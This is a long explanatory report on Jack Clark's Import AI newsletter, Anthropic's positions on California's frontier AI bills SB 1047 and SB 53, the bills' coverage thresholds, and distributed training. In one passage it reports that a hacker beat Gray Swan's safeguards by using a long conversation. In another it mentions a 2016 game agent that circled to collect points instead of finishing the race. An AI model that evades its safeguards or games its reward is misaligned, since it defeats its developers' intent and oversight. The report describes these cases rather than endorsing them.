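# Import AI and California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

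## The newsletter, its author and the two bills

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research, written by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2024 and 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53. Anthropic was one of the few companies the bills were meant to regulate, and it lobbied on both while Clark was writing about AI regulation in his newsletter.

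### Import AI

An issue usually has four to eight items, most of them about new research papers. Each item has a headline and a joking subtitle. Clark explains who did the work, what they built and how well it performed, quoting heavily, and then gives his own opinion in a paragraph headed "Why this matters". Most issues end with a very short science fiction story. The format has hardly changed. *Import AI 482*, published in 2026, opens with an item about a benchmark for software on Huawei's chips, under the same kind of headline.

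An item by Clark in *Import AI 380* shows how the two halves work. A startup, Gray Swan, released a model it described as unusually hard to trick into misbehaving. About a day later, a well-known hacker of such systems got past its defenses. Clark reports that this likely happened because the company seems to have tested a key defense against single messages, while the hacker used a longer conversation. In "Why this matters", he suggests that letting someone type anything they like into a model is about as risky as giving them physical access to a computer. Readers looking for his views on policy will mostly find them in this second half, in items about papers on other subjects.

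Clark writes for people who already follow the field. In *Import AI 428*, he reports a comparison of ten optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) without explaining what an optimizer is. Some of the people he covers talk to him directly. In *Import AI 381*, he passes on what the startup Prime Intellect told him on Twitter about its next training run.

He occasionally devotes much of an issue to an essay. Issue 375, from June 2024, has a long one looking back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because its staff worried about misuse. Issue 431, from October 2025, has the text of a speech. Much of his writing about regulation is in these two pieces, where he discusses it in general terms.

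### From reporter to Anthropic

In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) recounts his own career. He was a technology journalist who spent years reading about data centers and the software that ran on them. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in an image recognition contest, and progress sped up. Clark says he got worse at his job because he spent all his time printing out and reading research papers. He joined OpenAI soon after its founding and became its policy director. He worked there with Dario Amodei, and in December 2016 the two published a blog post about a game-playing program that steered a burning boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

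Clark, Amodei and several other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. Ingram's *Should we be afraid of AI?*, written after the October 2025 speech, calls Clark the company's head of policy. Clark held that job while both bills went through the legislature. In March 2026 Anthropic made him head of public benefit, in charge of the Anthropic Institute, its new group for studying AI's effects on society.

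Readers of the newsletter have to keep Clark's position at Anthropic in mind, but it isn't obvious in which direction to correct for it, because it gives him reasons to want some rules and resist others. The usual worry is regulatory capture, where a regulated company shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic can afford lawyers and safety testers that a small startup can't, so a law with high fixed costs might help it. But a law that made developers pay for disasters could cost Anthropic a great deal.

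Clark sometimes discloses his ties to the subjects he covers. In *Import AI 420* (2025), he discusses a proposal to regulate large frontier AI companies and says he must sometimes "step out from the costume of 'Jack who writes Import AI'" and speak as someone who works at Anthropic. In issue 381, he notes that a former colleague wrote a policy proposal he covers. He is less consistent about products. In *Import AI 429* (2025), he thanks Anthropic's in-house economist for help with one item and mentions that a blog post was written by someone at the company, but he doesn't mention that Anthropic makes Claude Opus 4.1 when he reports that it came first on an OpenAI test of professional work.

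The newsletter and Anthropic's letters also have different purposes. In *Import AI 377*, Clark says he spends much of the newsletter being confused or unsure in public about his policy positions, partly in reaction to people in AI policy who, as he sees it, make confident statements about things they haven't thought hard about. A company writing to a legislator has to say which clauses it wants changed, so it can't write that way. Readers therefore can't reliably infer what Anthropic wanted from his doubts in the newsletter, or what he privately thinks from Anthropic's letters. His posts and speeches elsewhere fall somewhere between the two. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* quotes his X post supporting SB 53, which began "We have long said", with "we" meaning Anthropic.

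### SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Bills in a state legislature rarely get national attention, but this one did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* gives the reason: the bill would have applied to every company doing business in California, and so might have set a precedent well beyond the state. (The center was not a neutral observer. Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill.)

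Early versions would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers. They also allowed penalties or orders against developers that broke safety rules, even if no damage had yet occurred, which Anthropic called "pre-harm enforcement". The Assembly amended the bill on 3 July. On 23 July Anthropic asked for a narrower bill in a "support if amended" letter, which withholds support unless legislators make listed changes.

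The changes, made in amended texts of 19 and 22 August, removed the Frontier Model Division and most of the penalties that didn't depend on harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, credited Anthropic with many of the amendments made in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. He thought some of the bill's many changes were plain improvements, but that a few big compromises made to meet objections had weakened its protections somewhat. On 21 August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

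The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that it had galvanized a debate about innovation, safety and how much of this work a state government should do. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting among other things to its use of size and cost to determine which models it covered.

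### SB 53, 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would take advice from outside experts. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the resulting group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and a final one in June.

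Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and in July he expanded it along the lines the group had suggested. Its main provisions were now transparency requirements, which are legal duties to publish or report information. The bill did not include a rule on how a company must build the model.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law because Washington is too slow*, the company said that it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime, and that it had drawn on the lessons of SB 1047. Others in the industry opposed such state laws. AI News reports that two executives at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned the week before that state AI bills could violate the US Constitution by restricting trade between states. In August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had written to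 Newsom against rules that might drive startups out of California, without naming SB 53.

The legislature passed SB 53 on 13 September 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a weaker sequel to SB 1047 and said it would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

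### What the two bills contained

Both bills used a compute threshold, which limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, in this case 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). Both also required a safety framework, a developer's written account of how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks. SB 1047's term for this was "safety and security protocol", and SB 53's is "frontier AI framework". The table follows the final text of each bill, which matters most for the SB 53 fine because some press summaries took a higher figure from an earlier draft.

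| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million; also anyone who fine-tunes such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included |
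| Duties | Write, follow and publish a safety framework; be able to shut the model down; take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. All covered developers: publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if life is in imminent danger) |
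| Enforcement | Attorney General; court orders at any time; for developers' safety breaches, fines only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations | Attorney General; fines up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only, with no need to show harm |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could seek damages, including punitive damages | Nothing new; existing law applies |
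| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, including contractors' staff, who report to the state; anonymous internal channel | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks; anonymous internal channel at large developers |

The bills also set different thresholds for a disaster. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused in certain ways, such as by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 also had a know-your-customer rule, which would have required sellers of computing power to identify customers who bought enough to train a large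 model.

SB 53 allows fines in some cases where the final SB 1047 generally would not have, but SB 1047 allowed larger ones. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for reporting an incident late or departing from its own framework, even if nobody has been hurt. Under SB 1047, the state could have sought a court order at that stage, but the developer generally could not have been fined until there was harm or an imminent threat. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the lowest cost at which SB 1047 applied to a newly trained model, a first fine could have reached $10 million, ten times the most SB 53 allows for one violation. SB 1047's maximum would have risen with the cost of the model.

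### Whether Clark named the bills

Clark names neither bill in thirteen issues from the months around them: eight from 2024 (371, 375, 376, 377, 380, 381, 383 and 384) and five from 2025 (420, 428, 429, 430 and 431). The newsletter has passed 480 issues, so he may well have named the bills in others.

Several of the thirteen issues come close to the subject. *Import AI 371* (Clark, 2024), published on 6 May while SB 1047 was before the Senate, recommends an interview with Brian Chau, an advocate who thinks many of the policy ideas inspired by AI safety are likely to do more harm than good. In issue 375, Clark criticizes proposals for new "state-level bureaucracies", at a time when SB 1047 would still have created one. Issue 380 came out on 29 July, six days after Anthropic's letter. Issue 381, published a week later, discusses know-your-customer rules for computing power as a general idea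 but doesn't mention that SB 1047 contained such a rule. *Import AI 384*, from the late summer, includes an item on people who oppose AI regulation for ideological reasons, but it doesn't mention the bill either.

The dates are even closer in 2025. Issue 428 appeared on the day Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its items include a weeding robot in a soybean field and a hacking tool hidden in a USB cable. Issue 429 appeared on the day Newsom signed the bill. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the first issue after the signature, covers a study of whether the race for advanced AI makes war more likely. Clark apologizes that the issue is short, explaining that he had been preparing and giving a speech at a conference in Berkeley. In the speech, which he printed in issue 431, he urged the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about their systems. He didn't mention that California had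 enacted a law requiring some of that less than a week earlier.

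## What Anthropic asked to change in SB 1047, and Clark's warnings about regulatory power

On 3 June 2024, seven weeks before Anthropic told California's legislature what it wanted changed in SB 1047, Clark published "GPT2, Five Years On", in which he argues for caution about giving governments power over AI. The essay names no bill, but some of the ideas he objects to resemble parts of SB 1047 as it then stood.

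### Clark's essay on GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, its staff listed ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing. In *Import AI 375*, Clark concludes that all of this happened, but mostly much later and with much better models, and that the harm so far seems smaller than he and his colleagues expected. The most disruptive use has probably been producing low-grade text for money, which nobody at OpenAI had listed.

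Clark has some explanations for the misses. The team had imagined a wrongdoer about as skilled and well funded as OpenAI, and very few exist. Much of the misuse came only after products like ChatGPT made the models easy to use. The team had studied how synthetic news articles compared with real ones, but it had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. He also suspects that holding GPT-2 back made other groups more eager to build and release their own versions. Training such a model soon became so cheap that no restriction could have lasted.

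He concludes that people who understand a technology can often predict what kinds of harm it will do, but are bad at predicting when, how widely and how severely. He calls this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present rules. He would rather campaign for "a couple of ideas you think are robustly good in all futures" than bet on measures designed for one future.

He then argues that governments rarely give back a power once they have it. "Policy is a ratchet", he writes, so whatever power a government gets today is the least it will have later. The two arguments reinforce each other, because a permanent rule based on a wrong forecast is worse than either problem alone.

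Clark says he is "increasingly at odds" with several ideas then popular in AI policy. They include licenses for developing AI, a worldwide pause, rules that make it harder to release large open-source models, and new "government or state-level bureaucracies" that put compliance barriers in front of deployment. It isn't clear whether "state-level" meant a state like California or a national government. His cautionary example is a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he says appears to have discouraged the building of reactors. He grants that these ideas have some merit, but thinks people should treat the power structures that would result as dangerous in themselves.

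The evidence for all this is thin. GPT-2 is one case, and in that case the forecasters were too alarmed. People who are bad at timing could just as easily be caught out by a harm that arrives early, and then the cautious policy would be the costly one. Clark says that history supports the ratchet, but he doesn't give an example of a government refusing to return a power. (The nuclear example is about a regulator slowing an industry down, which is a different complaint.)

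Clark also writes that if AI keeps improving as he and his colleagues expect, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", and he isn't sure that anyone has properly considered the downsides of doing so. Monitoring is the one government activity he still backs with confidence. In its 2019 post, OpenAI had urged governments to track AI's effects on society and measure what the systems could do, and Clark had since pressed for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that works on technical standards. He thinks monitoring would be useful however fast AI improves, because so many disputes about AI policy are really about the speed of progress.

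### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) sent its "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied Wiener. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it. Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) was the first to report the letter, two days later.

Anthropic already supported what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier developers should have a safety framework, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. It said private companies lacked enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks alone. Its main proposal was to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. The state would mostly let developers choose their own precautions and hold them responsible if a catastrophe followed.

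Anthropic was responding to the 3 July version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which would have let the Attorney General seek a fine for any breach of a developer's safety duties from 2026 on, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that the field was too young for this. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and although its leaders had spent months drafting it, they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic also argued that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, might be wrong about which precautions worked. It wanted the state to act before a disaster only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a framework, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Each company would decide what went into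 its own framework.

The August amendments limited fines for developers' safety breaches to those that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This went a little further than Anthropic had asked, because Anthropic had accepted enforcement against a company that published no framework. Under the final text, that failure alone would not have led to a fine.

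However, the version that the California Legislature passed dropped a limit on court orders. The July version let a judge order a developer to change or shut down a model only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the bill's co-sponsor, presents the change as a simplification. California courts already grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so in his view they would still be hard to obtain.

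**Liability.** Anthropic thought that developers had a duty to look into catastrophic misuse of their AI models and take reasonable steps against it, because they can in principle train a model to refuse. By contrast, courts don't blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, since the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic also thought that if a catastrophe did happen, the quality of the developer's framework should help a court decide whether it had taken "reasonable care".

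The legislature agreed. Under the final text, courts must consider how good the framework was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with the frameworks of developers with similarly powerful models, though none of these factors is conclusive. The July version had a weaker provision, under which the Frontier Model Division would have drafted model jury instructions on the framework's rigor and quality. The amendments also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" against disaster with a duty of reasonable care, which Calvin describes as the most common standard in existing liability law.

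Anthropic asked the legislature to drop the new Frontier Model Division, arguing that its mandate was broad and vague and that its political agenda might harm startups as well as large developers. It suggested giving an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, only the power to raise the compute threshold so that the law covered fewer models.

The amended bill removed the division but gave the agency wider powers. The agency could have adjusted the compute threshold, issued safety guidance, and written binding regulations for the auditors who would check developers each year, whereas the division's guidance on audits would have been optional. Mandatory audits would have begun in 2026, two years earlier than in the July text. A Board of Frontier Models, expanded from five members to nine, would have overseen the agency's work.

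Anthropic wanted to delete the bill's know-your-customer rule for cloud companies because it duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with how developers behave. The legislature kept it. This left another small piece of pre-harm enforcement in the bill, since cloud companies that broke the rule could have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation even if no harm was shown.

The July text required a senior officer of each developer to certify the company's compliance every year, under penalty of perjury. Anthropic listed removing this penalty among its minor requests, and the legislature agreed. The certificate became a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General, and Calvin says the amended bill created no new criminal liability.

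The letter had a number of other requests, with mixed results:

| Anthropic's request | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Drop the rule that developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices | Agreed |
| Have developers publish a redacted safety framework instead of filing it with the new division | Agreed; the Attorney General could ask for the full version |
| Ease the demand for precise, reproducible tests before training | Largely agreed; developers would record their tests before release |
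| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly; a $10 million minimum, without the 10% rule |
| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage of a few copies | Partly; the bill stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not forbid it |
| Protect only developers' direct employees as whistleblowers, and only for reports about the safety framework | Mostly refused; contractors no longer needed their own reporting channels |
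| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused |

thezvi, in *AI #78*, scored the letter item by item. Of six major requests, he counted three that Anthropic got outright, two that it mostly got and one that it didn't get. Of nine minor ones, he counted five as met or nearly met, three as partly met and one as refused. That is a little generous. He scored the whistleblower request as met, though not exactly, but the final bill still protected people who reported a dangerous model even when their employer had broken no law, which is much wider than Anthropic wanted.

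### A weak framework and no accident

Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 using $200 million of computing power. It publishes a safety framework and follows it fully, but the framework's tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons are so thin that no careful developer would rely on them. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and no disaster is imminent.

Under the July text, the company has already broken the law, because its framework doesn't give reasonable assurance against catastrophe. The Attorney General can sue for a fine of up to $20 million (10% of the computing cost), and up to $60 million for a later violation. But a judge can't order the company to fix or withdraw the model, because the model has neither hurt anyone nor created an imminent risk.

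Under Anthropic's proposal, the state can't act at this stage, because the company has a framework, follows it and is honest about it, and the company decides what the framework contains. The weak tests matter only if someone later uses the model to cause a catastrophe. Then they count against the company in court, and it may share liability for the damage.

Under the final text, the state can't fine the company, but it can ask a judge to order better precautions. It would have to persuade the judge that the company had failed to take reasonable care and that the danger justified an order. The yearly audit might help, because the auditor has to list any breaches and the company has to publish a redacted copy of the report. If the company's failure later injures someone or damages property, the state can seek the $20 million fine and damages, even if the harm isn't catastrophic.

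Some accounts at the time got the final version wrong. According to one carried by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, the Attorney General could seek a court order only after a catastrophe. The bill's text gave the Attorney General a much stronger power than that.

### The letter to Newsom

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor on 21 August, this time in a letter signed by Dario Amodei. He described the amended bill as halfway between Anthropic's version and the original. He called it "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

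Amodei thought the main benefit was requiring companies to adopt a safety framework and tell the truth about it. Some developers still had none, and nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs. His remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. He called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders "a vector for overreach", and feared that the agency's rules for auditors could bring back some of the prescriptive regulation that the amendments had removed. He also listed the requests on cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers that had been refused. But he expected the burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

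The letter also set out what Anthropic wanted from any law on frontier models. Amodei considered transparency essential but not enough, because companies could publish very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes. He thought detailed rules might make sense later, perhaps in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked.

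People read the letter differently. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had "announced its support". Clark had been more careful when he shared the letter on social media, commenting that it "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits", according to McKay in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*. He was warmer in a remark that the broadcaster KQED quoted in 2025, calling SB 1047 "a promising first step". The two comments are compatible, but the first is the better guide to Anthropic's formal position because it was about the letter itself.

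### Where the essay and the letters agree

Clark, in his essay, and Anthropic, in its letters, both worried about officials acting on too little knowledge. Clark objected to new bureaucracies, and Anthropic asked the legislature not to create one. Anthropic instead proposed letting the existing agency change the threshold only to cover fewer models, which is roughly what someone who believed in the ratchet would propose. Clark wanted policies that would work however the future turned out. Anthropic made a similar case for deterrence, arguing that it should appeal even to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could choose not to prepare for dangers they didn't believe in and accept the liability if they were wrong.

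Clark had just warned against justifying rules with predictions about when a danger will arrive, but Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse might come in as little as one to three years, and gave this as a reason not to wait for Congress. Liability for catastrophes, the center of the company's proposal, doesn't appear in Clark's essay.

As head of policy, Clark probably contributed to the letters, but he signed neither, and the similarities don't show that his essay influenced them. The one direct connection is a paper on "regulatory markets" that Clark co-wrote. Anthropic links to it in the letter when suggesting private regulators as a possible incentive, and Clark mentions the same idea in the essay as a way of monitoring AI.

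### Whether Anthropic weakened the bill

The amendments dismayed several people who wanted a strong law, and thezvi collected their reactions. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that the news "broke my heart". He said the state could now use the law only after something really bad had happened, and rich companies might easily get around a standard as loose as reasonable care. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, listed what the amendments had removed, including the new agency and the threat of perjury. David Manheim thought the bill was now unlikely to reduce the risk from dangerous models by much. The journalist Kelsey Piper still thought it was better than no law, but that the latest changes hurt its central aim of overseeing very powerful systems.

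In a statement quoted in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable" and said he believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Some skeptics softened their views. thezvi quotes Samuel Hammond, who had thought earlier versions went too far and now found the bill "very reasonable", and Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who said the changes addressed his two main objections. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, agreed that the bill was considerably better but still opposed it. thezvi thought the new version, though weaker, had a better ratio of benefits to drawbacks and a better chance of becoming law.

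Marcus overstated his case, since the state could still have gone to court before an accident. But the critics were right that a company with a bad framework would no longer have faced a fine until somebody was hurt or about to be. Anthropic had pressed hardest for that change. It wasn't the only one asking for amendments, and not all of its requests weakened the bill. Publishing the frameworks gave outsiders something to check, and the new test of reasonable care gave developers a reason to write good ones. But if Anthropic had got everything it asked for, the state would have had less power than the final text gave it.

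The other complaint is that Anthropic won most of these concessions and then withheld its support. thezvi had called on the company to back the bill publicly and said that he would trust it less if it stayed neutral. Anthropic didn't break a promise, since it had committed to support the bill only if the legislature made all of its changes, and had warned that it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some. Still, no legislature was likely to accept such a long list in full, and by August the company believed that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Endorsing the bill then would have been largely consistent with its earlier position and might have somewhat influenced Newsom, whom OpenAI and several members of Congress were urging not to sign.

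One argument for the amendments was that they would help the bill become law, but the bill failed to become law. Newsom's objection to judging models by their size and cost applied equally to Anthropic's proposed version, which kept both tests.

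## Which developers the rules cover, and how training methods can escape them

Both bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same one President Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI. SB 1047 adds a second test based on cost, while SB 53 adds one based on revenue. The choice of test makes a big difference to which developers have to do what.

### The coverage tests

Under SB 1047's $100 million cost test, the developer would have estimated the cost of training a model from average cloud prices when training began. From 2027, a state agency could have adjusted the bill's compute threshold but not the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

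The bill would have covered only models that exceeded both the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the cost threshold of $100 million, so falling prices would have exempted some large models. In issue 367 of Import AI, from spring 2024, Clark used "napkin math" to estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, the bill would have applied only to models trained with more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing had then halved, that minimum would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26.

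SB 53 has no cost test. It covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model, and the count of computing operations includes any fine-tuning the developer does later. The $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties is based on the previous year's revenue. Only the legislature can change these numbers, but California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

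Suppose a startup with rich investors and $50 million in sales spends $300 million training a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have applied to it in full. Under SB 53 it has only the lighter duties, and the state can't fine it for breaking them.

### Newsom's objection to size and cost

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by the risks they actually posed. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so.

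Newsom also complained that SB 1047 would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. But he wanted a law based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

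Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. His first point was fair, because covering small models would widen the law, while exempting the basic uses of large ones would narrow it.

The bill's supporters had defended the size test as a way to leave startups and university researchers alone. The test is also practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, when there is no model to test for danger. Regulating by use suits hiring software or medical devices, but not the disasters SB 1047 addressed, since someone designing a biological weapon won't declare a high-risk use.

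Newsom's argument was stronger for specialized models. Biden's order had a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and SB 1047 had nothing similar. The legislature could have fixed that with one more clause. But SB 53 has no such clause either, and Newsom signed it with the same 10^26 threshold he had objected to a year earlier.

### Clark on falling costs

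Clark has argued for years that policies based on computing power have loopholes. He discusses such policies in general, without naming either California bill. The measures he names, in issue 367, are Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act.

Part of the argument is about cost. In his essay on GPT-2, Clark takes a public estimate that the model cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculates that the same job would cost $250 in 2024. He doubles both figures to be conservative, which gives $100,000 and $500. This 200-fold drop in five years is why he thinks no restriction could have lasted. Issue 381 describes a similar case, in which researchers spent $1,890 to train an image generator that came close to a 2022 model. Models of that kind had previously cost more than $100,000. Clark adds that frontier models still cost far more.

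Clark attributes the fall in GPT-2's cost to cheaper computing and better algorithms, but these affect a compute threshold differently. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, which brings them under the law. Better algorithms let a company get the same abilities from fewer operations, so it can stay below the threshold. Because Clark doesn't separate the two, his 200-fold figure doesn't measure how fast a threshold goes out of date.

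GPT-2 was also a very old model by 2024. A compute threshold is meant to cover the first developers to reach a new and possibly dangerous ability, and it can do that even if everyone else reaches it a few years later. Clark is right that a threshold can't stop those later developers from reaching it.

Issue 367 describes a cheaper method that could escape the rules. The company Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to combine existing models into new ones, without further training of the usual kind. One small model made this way beat some Japanese-language models ten times its size. Clark expected people to recombine most openly available models like this. SB 1047 partly addressed the problem by extending the original developer's duties to modified versions of its model.

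### How distributed training works

Companies usually train a large model in one data center because the chips must constantly exchange updates. Distributed training reduces the need for constant exchange. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each site gets a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for up to 500 steps. The sites then pool their changes and start again from the combined result. Without such methods, training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 over ordinary home connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

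In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect published an open-source version of DiLoCo and used it to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The training used 32 chips in Canada, Finland and two US states, and kept them busy 90 to 95% of the time. Clark saw a problem for know-your-customer rules, which assume that customers buy computing power in big blocks. A customer could now chain together smaller blocks from several providers to complete a training run that would otherwise have been closely monitored.

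A developer might have avoided the check required by SB 1047's know-your-customer rule by splitting a training job among five providers. The rule, which Anthropic had asked the legislature to delete for other reasons, applied to operators of very large clusters, and only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A model trained across several providers would still have been covered, because the bill counted operations wherever they took place.

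Clark often returned to distributed training. In issue 367, he writes that much of AI policy assumes a model sits in one big data center, and that Google's work on training across many sites "will inherently break AI policy that focuses on centralized compute controls". In issue 380, he says controlling hundreds of scattered servers is much harder than controlling one data center, but warns that success with a 1.3-billion-parameter model doesn't show how well the method works for the largest models.

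By April 2025, in issue 409 of Import AI, Clark thought that loose federations might eventually join the race for powerful AI, which policymakers had assumed only a few rich organizations could enter. Prime Intellect had just begun training a 32-billion-parameter model. Clark had predicted a run of that size by then, and he now predicted one of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. It came early. The headline of issue 418, in June, included the phrase "100b distributed training run".

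These parameter counts make the progress look faster than it was. Prime Intellect's 32-billion-parameter run, for instance, refined an existing model rather than training one from scratch. Whether the California bills cover a model depends on the number of operations used to train it.

### How far below the threshold the runs were

A common rule of thumb for the number of training operations is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the small pieces of text a model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the model takes about four more.

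In issue 384, Clark covers a training method that cut communication between chips 857-fold in a test by the startup Nous Research. He wrote that it "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger". The test trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens. At roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, that took about 7.6 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/130,000 of the 10^26 threshold in both bills.

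Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to be the largest distributed training run of the year for which both the parameter and token counts are public. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could join over the internet, and a blockchain-based system checked and rewarded their work. Each participant trained for 30 steps at a time and compressed its updates more than 146-fold before sending them. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The bills' threshold of 10^26 operations is still about 210 times higher.

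The table compares these with other runs. The figures for INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model, and for Meta's Llama 3 come from issue 393 of Import AI (December 2024). Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how they trained Pluralis-8B, a July 2026 model, over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Times below 10^26 |
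|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous Research test, 2024 | 1.2 billion | 105 billion | 7.6 × 10^20 | 130,000 |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Largest Llama 3, 2024 (not distributed over the internet) | 403 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3 |

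Even Meta's largest model of 2024 would have been below the threshold. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a Meta model from 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) calls Covenant-72B "a long way from the frontier" and estimates that it was trained on about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

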